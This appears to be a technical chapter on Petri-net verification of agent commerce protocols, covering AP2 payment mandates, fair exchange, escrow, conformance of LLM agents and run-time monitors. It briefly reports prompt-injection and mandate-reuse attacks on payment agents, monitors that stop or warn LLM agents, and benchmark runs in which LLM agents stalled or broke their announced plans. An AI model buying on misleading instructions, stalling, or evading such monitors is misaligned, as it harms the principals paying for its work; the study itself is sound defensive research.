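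Researchers first proposed adding recursion to Petri nets to model a multi-agent system. In *On Abstraction-Based Deadlock Analysis of Service-Oriented Systems Modeled with Recursive Petri Nets*, published in August 2026, Hartnick, Weißbach and Kühn applied recursive nets to four software services. The main service orders one job from service B and another from service C, then calls service A. A orders its own job from C, and the result makes A wait for a job from B that it never ordered, so the system deadlocks. An ordinary net that doesn't record who ordered each job misses this deadlock, because in that net the job B finished for the main service can release A. The recursive net keeps the two orders apart, so it detects the deadlock.

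Reachability remains decidable for recursive nets, though not for nested Petri nets, a different extension in which tokens can themselves be nets. But Hartnick and colleagues describe a search that explores the tree markings in order of distance from the start, and it is sure to end only if it finds a deadlock or the graph is finite. It runs forever on a deadlock-free system that can keep creating copies. They worked through their one example by hand. Their current translation lets a parent finish while a job it started is still running, which can hide a deadlock in that job.

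A limit on delegation makes the graph finite if each agent's own net is bounded, though the graph may still be large. If an agent can have at most two sub-agents, and each of those can have two more, up to seven agents can be active at once. If each has eight possible markings, as in the repaired purchase, the seven together have 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, possible combinations of markings.

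## Payment authority and fair exchange

The buyer's principal can still lose money on a purchase that passes every check described so far. In one ending of the IOTP purchase, the consumer paid but did not receive the goods, although every party's record was accurate. A principal who lets an agent spend money needs at least three further guarantees, and a designer can write each as a property of markings or runs.

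| What the principal needs | As a property | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No payment without authority | in every run, an approval of the purchase comes before the charge | safety |
| No double payment | no reachable marking has two tokens in the place that counts charges for one purchase | safety |
| No loss of money without goods | no run stops with the money gone and neither goods nor a refund | safety |
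| | every payment eventually leads to goods or a refund | liveness |

The last guarantee needs a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property covers only final markings, because forbidding every marking in which the buyer has paid and the goods have not arrived would rule out sending anything by post. The liveness property excludes runs in which a parcel stays in transit forever.

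### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for proving that a user authorised what an agent buys. Google announced it in September 2025 and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. The experiments in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) still used that version in September. AP2 works inside a commerce protocol such as UCP, which handles the catalogue and checkout messages. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles.

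| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| shopping agent | finds products, puts together the order and makes the purchase |
| merchant | signs the final order and checks that the agent may buy it |
| credential provider, such as a digital wallet | checks that the agent may pay and releases a payment credential |
| merchant payment processor | checks that the credential fits the order and processes the payment |
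| trusted surface | shows the user what they are approving and obtains their consent |

One company can fill several roles. An LLM may handle the communication for any role except the trusted surface, but deterministic code must do all the checks.

A mandate is a signed statement of what the agent may do. The checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the credential provider and the processor what it may pay. Both contain a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the order the merchant signed, so neither can be used for a different order. The merchant and the processor each reply with a signed receipt that records acceptance or an error. Together, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, though AP2 leaves settling disputes to others.

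A user who is present approves the final order directly. A user who wants the agent to complete the purchase alone signs "open" mandates that set limits. The agent later uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a specific order, and the merchant and the payment companies check that the order is within the limits. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user allows the agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one merchant, within an hour, for at most $200, and the agent buys them for $199.

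Google no longer develops AP2 alone. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, announced that its payments working group would develop the protocol further. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group, which is also working on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how parties define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how they represent and verify it as evidence. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is working on a similar problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes EMVCo's plan to let companies that handle a card payment see what the consumer authorised. AP2's rules may therefore change, and anyone who proves a property of version 0.2 will have to check that the proof holds for its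 successor.

### A mandate as a token

A small net can model the approval of one purchase. The place *mandate* holds a token once the user has approved it, and the place *charged* gets a token for each payment. The *charge* transition can treat the mandate in two ways.

| Version | *charge* takes a token from | *charge* puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| inspect | mandate | mandate, charged |
| consume | mandate | charged |

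In the inspecting version, the marking after one charge is {mandate, charged}, which is strictly larger than {mandate}, so the net is unbounded and can reach any number of charges. Checking the signature each time doesn't prevent repeat charges, because the signature remains valid after the first one.

In the consuming version, *charge* removes one token from mandate and adds one to charged, so in every reachable marking

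M(mandate) + M(charged) = 1.

There can be at most one charge. To cover authority as well, the designer can start the net earlier, with a token in a place called *asked* and an *approve* step that moves it to *mandate*. The three places then always hold exactly one token in total. Only *approve* can put a token in *mandate*, so every charge must follow an approval.

Payments sometimes fail, for example because the bank declines the card, so the agent needs a way to try again. Under AP2's rules, an agent that has used an open mandate for one order may not use it for another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. In the net, a *present* step would move the token from mandate to a place called *pending* and send a request to the processor. A rejection would move the token back to mandate.

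If the receipt gets lost, the agent is stuck. A timeout that moves the token from pending back to mandate would free the agent, but it would also make double payment possible again. If *present*, *timeout* and *present* fire in that order, two requests are in transit, and the processor can charge for both.

Keeping the token with the processor is safer. Suppose the processor has a place *unused* that starts with one token, and *charge* takes one token each from the request channel and *unused* and puts one in *charged*. Then M(*unused*) + M(*charged*) = 1 whatever the agent sends, because none of the agent's steps touches either place. The agent can retry any number of times, as long as the processor answers duplicates with a copy of the first receipt.

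AP2's documentation puts the main duty on the agent's side instead. The shopping agent must avoid signing overlapping mandates, whereas credential providers, card networks and processors only "MAY" reject them. Yet the same document tells designers to treat every LLM and agent as a potential attacker. It suggests one way to reconcile the two, which is to have deterministic code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. The token would then be out of the model's reach, though still on the agent's side. (Some AP2 mandates allow repeated payments within a budget, which takes more than a single token.)

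### Tests and proofs

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a February study by eBay researchers, identified two gaps in the first version of AP2. The specification didn't require anyone to refuse a mandate that had already been used, and it didn't strictly tie the use of a mandate to the intended merchant at the moment of payment. The first gap can cause trouble even without an attacker, since software often repeats a request when the reply is slow.

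They built a verifier that sits between the agents and the payment system and makes two extra checks. It compares a hash of the current task, agent, merchant and permitted action with the hash in the mandate. It also records each mandate's unique number and rejects any mandate whose number it has already recorded. They tested it with simulated agents and a mock merchant, and compared it with a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates.

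| Checks beyond signature and expiry | Mandate reused in the same context | Mandate reused or redirected in another context |
|---|---|---|
| none | missed | missed |
| context only | missed | caught |
| single use only | caught | missed |
| both | caught | caught |

The basic verifier caught none of the attacks and the full one caught all of them, with no false alarms. The full verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions per second, mostly to check signatures. Its perfect score is unsurprising, because a working check always catches the attacks it is designed for, and a verifier without that check can't. Lan and colleagues also attribute the score to the yes-or-no logic of the checks. The pattern in the table is more useful, and it also appears in a coloured net. Consuming the token alone limits the number of charges but allows the wrong merchant to make the one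 charge. A guard that compares merchants prevents this, but alone it allows the right merchant to charge twice.

In the net, a single transition both looks up a mandate's number and records it. A program might do this in two steps, and two simultaneous requests could then both pass the lookup. The eBay verifier therefore does both in one indivisible operation. It also deletes old numbers to save memory, which is safe only because it rejects any mandate older than the period for which it keeps them.

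AP2 version 0.2 added defences against reuse of mandates. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed this version in *Beyond the Mandate* and listed 48 threats, rating eight of them high. No complete public deployment existed, so they demonstrated attacks on their own testbed. On their ten-point scale, reusing a mandate scored 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 where several sub-agents could use the same approval at once. Misleading the agent before anyone signs scored 7.2. A consumed token prevents reuse but does not stop someone from misleading the agent. The ranking depends on the scale, however, which averages a conventional severity score with one for agent-specific features. On the conventional score alone, reuse scores higher, at 8.9 against 8.3.

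The earlier AP2 studies that Aviv and colleagues review appear to consist of attacks, tests and comparisons, with no formal proof of the protocol. Formal work on a rival, x402, has gone a little further. In x402, a web server answers a request by quoting a price, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment attached. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) models this as a change of state from "pending" to "delivered" and defines five invariants that a secure system should keep. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) formally defines the protocol's runs and gives security properties and theoretical results. Both papers also report attacks.

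*Token Budgets* (2026), a paper from another field, comes closest to a machine-checked proof of the consumed mandate. It limits how much an agent can spend on calls to a language model by storing the budget as a value that the program can use only once. Each call reduces the remaining budget, so total spending can't exceed the original budget. A proof checker and a model checker both confirmed the specification, but the paper treats this as a consistency check, not as a proof about the compiled program.

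### Why two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange

A consumed mandate protects the buyer from a second charge, but not from a seller who takes the payment and sends nothing. The repaired purchase net had no step for such a seller. Suppose we add one called *keep*, which takes the tokens from S1 and pay and puts one in Send. The search then finds a new dead marking, {B2, Send}, in which the buyer has paid and will wait forever. If the seller had to ship first, a dishonest buyer could instead keep the goods without paying.

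Cederquist and Dashti's *Formal Analysis of a Fair Payment Protocol* takes its definition of fair exchange from N. Asokan's 1998 thesis. Under this definition, known as strong fairness, when the protocol finishes, either each party has received the other's item or neither has lost its own. Weak fairness allows an exchange to end unfairly if the injured party can prove it to an outsider, which is roughly what AP2's signed records are for. Both are unrelated to fairness in the earlier sense, an assumption about which steps eventually happen.

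In 1980 Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed that no deterministic protocol lets two parties sign a contract fairly without a third party. In 1999 Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved a similar result for exchanges in general. A short argument shows the difficulty, using the term "secure" for a party that can get the other's item by its own steps, without sending anything more.

1. At the start neither party is secure, and after a successful exchange both are.
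2. Some step must therefore be the first to make a party secure. Suppose that party is the buyer.
3. The buyer didn't take that step. If it had, it could already have counted on taking it, and so would have been secure before. (Sending a message helps the buyer only once the seller reacts.)
4. So the seller took the step, and for the same reason the seller's own step can't have made the seller secure.
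5. The buyer is now secure and the seller is not, so the buyer can take the goods and stop.

The parties can reduce the loss by splitting up the exchange, if the goods are useful in parts. Someone buying a thousand pages of data could pay one cent for each page as it arrives, and then neither side could lose more than one page or one cent.

### Escrow

The argument depends on every step belonging to one of the two parties. A third party can take a step that secures both at once. In the following net, an escrow service holds the money or the goods until it has received both.

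| Transition | Whose step | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *deposit* | buyer | cash | held-cash |
| *deliver* | seller | item | held-item |
| *settle* | escrow service | held-cash, held-item | paid, delivered |
| *refund* | escrow service | held-cash | cash |
| *return* | escrow service | held-item | item |

Starting from {cash, item}, the net has five reachable markings and nine arcs, and the only dead marking is {paid, delivered}. Only *settle* puts tokens in paid or delivered, and it always fills both, so M(paid) = M(delivered) in every reachable marking. The seller therefore never has the money while the buyer lacks the goods. If either party abandons the exchange, the service can return the other's property.

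The invariant proves only the safety part. For liveness, the principal has to trust the service to settle or refund eventually, and a real service would need a deadline. The net also assumes that the service can hold the goods, which is realistic for a ticket or a software licence. With shoes, the service would hold only the money and release it on evidence of delivery, so somebody would have to judge that evidence.

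AP2 leaves fulfilment checks to other systems. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for clearing agents' purchases, points out that AP2 establishes the agent's authority and x402 moves the money, but neither determines whether the seller has met its obligation. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) adds a refundable escrow that links payment to fulfilment. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) requires valid AP2 mandates before a transaction can enter a separate settlement stage with escrow, collateral and a claims procedure. A successful AP2 receipt is therefore evidence that a merchant or processor accepted an order or a payment, not that the goods arrived.

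### A fair payment protocol under attack

Cederquist and Dashti checked a protocol for selling digital items that uses two trusted parties, a bank and a tamper-proof smart card belonging to the customer. It works as follows:

1. The card signs a payment order with a unique number and sends it to the vendor.
2. The vendor forwards the order to the bank, which blocks the money in the customer's account.
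3. The vendor sends the item to the card, which compares it with the published description.
4. The card asks whether the customer still wants the item.
5. If so, the card hands over the item and tells the bank to transfer the money. If not, it tells the bank to unblock the money.

The model is written in a process algebra, a textual notation for concurrent processes, but checking it still meant searching a finite graph of states, as with a Petri net. The checks were run with two honest parties, with a dishonest customer, and with a dishonest vendor. The dishonest party could intercept, delay and forge messages but not break the encryption. In every run, the bank transferred the money if and only if the customer received the item. The bank also never left money blocked after a failed exchange.

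These three results are safety properties of finished exchanges, so they would be useless if the attacker could prevent the exchange from finishing. For termination, Cederquist and Dashti checked AG EF done. As with the bargaining net, this guarantees an end only under a fairness assumption, here that messages between the card and the bank eventually get through. An attacker who could block them forever would defeat any protocol. The card also needs a timeout, because without one a customer could leave it waiting for an answer, and the termination check fails.

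The first attacker they modelled never forgot anything, so under the fairness assumption it would eventually send every message it could construct. Some of those messages could advance the protocol, so a faulty protocol that got stuck by itself might finish with the attacker present. They therefore modelled a second attacker that could forget what it knew and so was not forced to help.

State explosion limited the safety checks to three purchases at once and the termination checks with a dishonest party to one.

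### Documents and obligations

Long before software agents existed, international traders used documents as a form of escrow. A typical one is the bill of lading, which the carrier gives to the seller on receiving the goods. The buyer must hand it over to collect them. A bank can pay the seller in return for the bill, then pass the bill to the buyer once the buyer has repaid the bank. In the 1990s Ronald Lee and colleagues modelled these procedures as documentary Petri nets, which have separate kinds of places for documents and goods, and labels for obligations.

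| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
| *load* | goods at seller | goods at carrier, bill with seller |
| *present* | bill with seller | bill with bank, seller paid |
| *redeem* | bill with bank, buyer's money | bill with buyer, bank repaid |
| *collect* | bill with buyer, goods at carrier | goods at buyer |

In every reachable marking, the number of tokens in "goods at carrier" equals the total in the three places for the bill. A buyer who pays for the bill therefore knows that the carrier has the goods, but not that the crate contains what the seller promised. The bill works like a consumed mandate, since whoever hands it over no longer has it. An electronic bill needs similar protection because anyone can copy a file.

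Munindar Singh and others who work on agent protocols have objected that the order of messages does not capture what the messages mean. Suppose a seller sends an offer, the buyer accepts and pays, and the seller then returns the money and refuses to deliver. The seller has broken a promise if the offer was binding, but has done nothing wrong if it was only an invitation to place an order, even though the messages and their order are the same in both cases.

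Singh defines messages by the commitments they create. The expression C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent) means that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. A binding offer creates C(seller, buyer, buyer pays, seller ships). Payment makes the commitment unconditional, and shipping discharges it. A seller who trusts the buyer can also discharge the commitment by shipping before payment, which a fixed message order might needlessly forbid.

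A net can represent an unconditional commitment as a token. In the purchase with the dishonest seller, *pay* could also put a token in a place called *owed*, and *ship* could remove it. The bad ending would then be {B2, Send, owed}, which shows that the seller still owes the buyer, but the extra place would not make the seller any more likely to ship.

Singh's information-based protocols list, for each message, the facts that the sender must already know and the facts that the message establishes, so they need no explicit message order. A payment needs a price, so the buyer can't pay before an offer has set one. Each fact can have only one value within a purchase, so a repeated payment message is a copy of the first rather than a second payment.

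The objection holds for nets that contain only the parties' positions and messages, like the purchase net. It is weaker against Petri nets in general, because coloured tokens can carry the facts and extra places can record the commitments. But the designer has to add them, and a deadlock check does not detect whether they are missing.

### Price and intent

None of these models covers whether the price was good for the principal. In AP2's sneaker example, a guard can check that $199 is within the $200 limit, but not whether another shop sells the same pair for $120. Whether the price is good also depends on how much the user wants the shoes and what else they could do with the money. AP2's documentation claims only that the limits bound the damage if the agent chooses badly.

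The limits themselves can also be wrong. A misleading product page might lead the agent to draft a mandate for the wrong item, and a hurried user might approve it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested the first version of AP2 with malicious content, notes that the protocol does not guarantee trustworthy information behind a mandate. Every later check on such a mandate would succeed, because the signature is genuine, the hash matches and the token is in its place. The eBay verifier would accept it the first time and reject it only on a second attempt.

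## What a proof covers when an agent is learned

A buyer's agent that someone has misled can buy the wrong item at a bad price and still take every step in an order the protocol allows. Much of what the search proved about the repaired purchase still holds for this agent, such as that the seller can't ship before the payment arrives. Such proofs don't rely on the agent's judgement, so they can cover agents whose choices nobody can predict.

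### The transfer argument

Two premises carry a result from a net to real agents:

- The net leaves choices open. It lets each party take any step the protocol permits, without predicting which.
- The agents conform. They take only steps that the net permits.

Let N be the set of runs the net allows and A the set of runs the real agents can produce. Conformance means A ⊆ N. If the agents conform and a search proves that every run in N has a safety property, then every run in A has it too.

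This argument doesn't refer to the trained model. The search of the repaired purchase started from R0 and followed both *accept* and *reject*. A real buyer picks one, perhaps for a bad reason or because a product page contained hidden instructions, but the search has already covered the resulting run. The firm can retrain or replace the model without repeating the search, provided the new agent also conforms.

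A designer can break the premise that the net leaves each agent's choices open without noticing. Suppose a bargaining net has a guard that makes the buyer accept any offer below forty euros, because the firm's scripted buyer did so. A checker may then prove that the talks end once the seller goes below that price. If the firm replaces the script with an LLM, the guard becomes a prediction about the LLM, and the proof applies to the actual talks only if that prediction is correct.

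*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that treat the LLM as a "non-deterministic oracle", which may return any answer. Bollig and colleagues apply this idea in their coordination language, where every LLM call, tool call and human decision is an opaque action that returns a value of a stated type. They prove that the agent programs their compiler generates are deadlock-free whatever values these actions return, and they checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. The result holds even if an LLM writes the workflow at run time, but it doesn't cover whether the LLM's answers are correct or the task succeeds. They call a program deadlock-free if every partial run can be extended to a complete one. Like AG EF done, this means only that the run can still finish, and an LLM call that never returns would stop it from finishing.

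### A seller that keeps the money

Conformance is the harder premise to secure, because neither party owns the other's agent. A seller that takes the payment and closes the file doesn't conform to the repaired purchase net. Adding that step, *keep*, to the net gives the graph a tenth arc, from R4 to a ninth marking, the deadlock {B2, Send}. The original proof that {Bend, Send} is the only dead marking was correct, but it doesn't apply to this seller.

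The buyer's principal can try to make its own agent conform but cannot control the seller, so it is worth checking which results still hold if the seller misbehaves. To model the extreme case, the designer replaces the seller's part of the net with steps that can remove a token from acc, rej or pay, or add one to goods, at any time.

| Result | Seller conforms | Seller may also *keep* | Seller may do anything |
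|---|---|---|---|
| the buyer pays at most once | holds | holds | holds |
| the buyer never pays after rejecting | holds | holds | holds |
| the goods never leave before the payment arrives | holds | holds | fails |
| while a buyer who has paid waits, the payment or the goods are in transit | holds | fails | fails |

The two results about the buyer's own payments depend only on the buyer's agent. Its four places always hold one token in total, no step moves that token backwards, and none of the seller's steps affects it.

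Escrow gives a stronger guarantee in the same way. The equation M(paid) = M(delivered) depends only on the escrow service's steps, so it holds whatever the buyer and seller do, provided the service conforms and nobody else can change its records. The service can be a short script, which is much easier to inspect than a trained model.

### Agents that stop

An agent can also keep the purchase from completing by doing nothing, which breaks no rule. An enabled transition need not fire, so an agent that stops early still conforms to the protocol.

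| What happens | Where the repaired purchase stops |
|---|---|
| the buyer never answers the offer | R0 = {B0, S0} |
| the buyer accepts but never pays | R2 = {B1, S1} |
| the buyer pays, but the seller never reads the acceptance | R3 = {B2, acc, pay, S0} |
| the seller never ships | R4 = {B2, pay, S1} |
| the buyer never collects the goods | R5 = {B2, goods, Send} |

The net allows a further step from each of these markings, so none of them is dead. R2 is the deadlock of the first purchase net, which the repair was supposed to remove. At R4 the payment is still in its channel, but if that channel represents the seller's bank account, the buyer is as badly off as with *keep*.

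The transfer argument applies to freedom from deadlock, which is a safety property, but it shows only that the real purchase never reaches a marking, other than the intended end, from which the net allows no step. The purchase can still get stuck in a marking where the net allows a step, because the agents may not take one. Agents that use fewer of their options can get stuck in more markings.

For the same reason, most of soundness doesn't carry over to learned agents. Conforming agents still meet the requirement that nothing be left over when a case ends, but not the requirement that the case can always still finish, because an agent may never take the step that finishes it. An agent can also make transitions dead. If a buyer's model never rejects an offer, *reject* and *hear-reject* never fire. This isn't necessarily a fault. *Workflow modules* (Bruni, 2017), a set of lecture slides, describes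 a weaker standard, "weak soundness", for services that different firms design separately. It allows dead steps because a service is unlikely to use everything its partner offers.

To prove that the repaired purchase ends, the designer has to add a third premise, progress, which means that the agents don't all stop while one of them can still act. A protocol with loops also needs a fairness assumption or a limit on the number of steps. Someone checking a log can catch an agent that breaks the rules, but can't establish that a silent agent will never act. If the protocol sets a deadline, they can detect silence too, because an agent that misses the deadline has broken a rule.

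### Which partners a protocol works with

A buyer's agent can stop sending *reject* without harm, but a seller's agent that can't read rejections will leave any it receives unread. There is a theory of which choices an agent can safely give up.

An open net models one party's side of a protocol, with the message channels on its boundary and a list of intended final markings. Joining two open nets merges the channels they share. *An Operating Guideline Approach to the SOA*, by Massuthe, Reisig and Schmidt, uses the example of a vending machine that takes a coin, waits for someone to press "tea" or "coffee", and then delivers the drink. A customer who inserts a coin, presses "coffee" and takes the cup is a suitable partner. A customer who inserts a coin, forgets to press a button and waits for a drink deadlocks with the machine, although the machine has no fault. In the paper, a partner is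 a strategy for the machine if every dead marking of the joined net is an intended final marking.

A net is controllable if it has at least one such partner. This is a minimum requirement, and it doesn't guarantee that two controllable nets will work together. In the first purchase net, the seller ships after payment and the buyer pays after delivery, so they deadlock. Each is still controllable, because the seller works with a buyer who pays first and the buyer works with a seller who ships first. ERCIM News' *challenges in a service oriented world* also treats controllability as fundamental and notes that a service well designed in isolation may still cause a deadlock with others.

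Karsten Wolf's method for testing controllability, which Bruni works through, finds a partner if there is one:

1. Build an automaton of everything a partner could do by sending and receiving messages. Each state records all the markings the service might be in, given the messages so far.
2. Delete every state in which some channel could hold more than k messages, for a chosen limit k.
3. Delete every state in which the service could be stuck short of an intended end with no remaining move by the partner to help it. Repeat this until nothing changes.

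If the starting state goes too, no partner works. Otherwise, the remaining automaton describes the most general partner.

A seller that makes a decision privately can fail this test. Suppose it chooses between a card payment and a bank transfer, then waits for the matching message without telling the buyer which it chose. The buyer may send the wrong message, and if it sends both, one stays unread. No buyer can work reliably with this seller, however intelligent the buyer's model is. The seller can fix this by announcing its choice. Bollig and colleagues' compiler adds such announcements automatically, so that the party choosing a branch tells everyone the choice may affect. In one of their examples, A tosses a coin until it lands tails, and B has to take one step for every toss. B can't know when to stop unless A sends a message after every toss.

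A service is controllable if at least one partner works with it, but a firm that opens its marketplace to strangers' agents needs to know which partners work. Massuthe and colleagues propose that a service publish an operating guideline, which describes every suitable partner. The guideline gives the behaviour of the most permissive partner, which includes that of every other suitable partner, and sets conditions on what a partner may leave out. At the vending machine, a customer who has inserted a coin may leave out "tea" or "coffee" but not both. The customer may also press the button before inserting the coin, because the machine reads the two messages from separate channels.

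For the seller in the repaired purchase, a guideline would require a buyer to accept or reject, but not both. A buyer who accepts must also pay, either before or after accepting, and then collect the goods. A merchant could publish this guideline without revealing how its agent works. The original method covered only nets without loops. *Operating Guidelines for Finite-State Services* (Lohmann, Massuthe and Wolf, 2007) addresses finite-state services.

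Checking a partner against a guideline requires a finite description of what the partner does, and an LLM doesn't come with one. The designer can instead describe the software around the LLM, including every option the software leaves to the LLM. If the software lets the LLM accept and then do nothing indefinitely, the partner fails the check, even if the LLM would almost always pay.

### Models fitted to past behaviour

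Another approach, suggested by "almost always", is to estimate from logs how often an agent takes each step. With these estimates we can predict things that we can't predict from an ordinary net, such as how many sellers who reach R4 will ship. But even a perfect record doesn't prove that a default is impossible. Suppose a seller's agent has shipped in all of 200 logged purchases. If it defaults with a fixed probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 1.5%. The log is therefore compatible with a default rate of about one in 67 purchases, and also with an agent that ships cheap orders but will keep the money for the first expensive one.

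*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses fitted models to anticipate unsafe behaviour. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A model checker then computes the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

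In simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, 40.6% of runs were unsafe without the monitor. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced this to 2.6%, but also cut task completion from 59.4% to 10.4%. When the monitor warned the agent instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% of tasks were completed.

Their statistical guarantee has the form

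Pr(|estimated probability − true probability| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces to get the strong form of this guarantee. They used 30 per task, so the experiments suggest that the monitor is a useful alarm but don't guarantee that its probabilities are accurate. Even with enough traces, the guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. A bargaining agent that grows less willing with every turn would violate this assumption if the model recorded only whose turn it was.

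*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes testing the assumption before using the chain. The first test compares the chain with a model that also uses the previous state, and the second compares the predicted times to success with the observed ones. On 15 sets of artificial traces in which the previous state mattered, the first test rejected the chain every time and the second never did. In a separate experiment, chains fitted to half of the traces predicted the rate of success by each step in the other half to within 5.3 percentage points. Those traces were also artificial and came from Markov chains, so the result shows that the method can recover a chain that exists, but not whether real agents behave like one.

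A fitted chain also describes only one version of an agent in one setting. Retraining the model or changing its prompt can change every probability, so the firm has to collect new traces. Wang and colleagues collect theirs before deployment and don't update them while the monitor runs. The monitor adds its warnings to the prompt, so an agent that has just received one may no longer behave like the agent they sampled.

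### The dining philosophers

A new prompt can have a very large effect. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had LLMs play the dining philosophers, a classic deadlock problem associated with Edsger Dijkstra. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. On each turn an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds, or wait. A run lasts up to 30 turns and counts as a deadlock if all five agents ever hold exactly one fork at the same time, or if they haven't eaten enough meals by the end.

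The default prompt explained this kind of deadlock and told the agents to avoid it. These were the deadlock rates without communication, from 20 or 30 runs each:

| Agent | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| random moves | 13% | 0% |

The figures are rough because there were so few runs, and GPT-5.2 was not clearly worse than random moves. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the rates may not describe current agents.

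In Petri-net terms, a table where everyone holds one fork is not a dead marking, since any agent can still release its fork, so a deadlock check would pass this game. The designer would have to list the state as forbidden, and a search would then find it. The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as this state occurs, so the 90% doesn't measure how often the agents would have stayed stuck. Claude's results with one agent acting at a time are clearer evidence of stalling. About 36% of its actions in the deadlocked runs were to wait, compared with 11% for Gemini in successful runs. In the runs that hit the time limit, no agent ever held two forks and none released the one it had, though every move was legal.

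Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all agents still acting at once.

| Condition | Deadlock rate |
|---|---|
| default | 90% |
| one round of messages before each move | 87% |
| three rounds | 0% |
| five rounds | 5% |
| ten agents instead of five | 10% |
| prompt without a stated goal | 100% |
| prompt to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% |
| prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% |
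| prompt with a fixed order for grabbing forks | 0% |

With one more paragraph in its prompt, the agent didn't deadlock in any of 20 runs, but a chain fitted to the default runs would have predicted a 90% deadlock rate. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability. That goes too far, since the models differed widely under the same default protocol and only Gemini was tested with the full set of changes. They also count the prompt as part of the protocol. If the protocol is the set of rules for who may do what and when, extra rounds of messages change it, but a prompt changes only the agent.

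This distinction affects what one can prove. The deadlock was rarer with ten agents but still reachable, so a search would find it at both sizes. Under the fixed order, even-numbered agents are supposed to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. If they all do, some pair of neighbours reach first for the fork between them. Only one can get it, and the other holds nothing. The state in which every agent holds one fork therefore can't arise, and a net that allowed only those moves would be free of this deadlock. The prompt, however, leaves the other moves available and relies on the model to avoid them. The 20 runs with this prompt had no deadlocks, which is compatible with a true deadlock rate as high as 16%.

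Agents' announcements are an even weaker basis for a proof. With three rounds of messages, Gemini's agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. That was enough to prevent deadlock in all 20 runs, but a net in which every announcement was binding would have been wrong about nearly one move in four.

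## Keeping agents to the protocol at run time

An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its prompt. A monitor, which is a program on the channel between the parties, can prevent some of these violations because it receives each message before delivery and can reject it.

A Petri net can supply the monitor's rules. The monitor stores the current marking, and when an agent tries to send a message, it looks up the matching transition. If the transition is enabled, the monitor fires it and forwards the message. Otherwise it returns the message to the sender and leaves the marking unchanged. Suppose the buyer in the repaired purchase has accepted but not yet paid, so the marking is R2 = {B1, S1}. If the seller tries to ship now, the monitor finds no token in pay and returns the message. A second acceptance from the buyer also fails, because B0 is empty. Each check involves only a few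 places, so state explosion doesn't slow it down.

With such a monitor, the buyer's principal no longer has to trust the seller's agent to send messages in the right order. But if the seller takes the payment and then sends nothing more, the monitor has no message to reject.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a system's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can observe only the current run up to the present step, so it must judge each run by itself and reject a bad one after finitely many steps. It also can't allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the system may stop before then. Schneider shows that only safety properties can be enforced this way.

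In one of Schneider's examples, once a customer has paid, the service provider may do nothing except serve that customer. A monitor can enforce this rule, but the provider can comply by doing nothing at all. A rule that the provider must eventually serve the customer would be a liveness property, which no monitor of this kind can enforce.

Recent monitors for LLM agents also use rules about earlier events. *VIGIL* (2026) treats requirements such as performing a check before an action as safety properties. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses rules that can refer only to tool outputs from earlier steps.

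Detecting a violation is often easier than preventing it. Researchers call a requirement monitorable if every finite log could continue in some way that lets a monitor decide conclusively whether the requirement has been met or has failed.

| Requirement | Can a log show it has failed? | Can a log show it has been met? | Can blocking enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the buyer never pays twice | yes | not while another payment is possible | yes |
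| the buyer eventually receives the goods | no | yes | no |
| the buyer receives the goods within three days of paying | yes | yes | no |
| in a market that never closes, every purchase is eventually settled | no | no | no |

The first three requirements are monitorable and the last is not. The three-day limit is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because, as Schneider explains, a monitor can stop a system but not time. If a limit counts steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the system before the limit passes.

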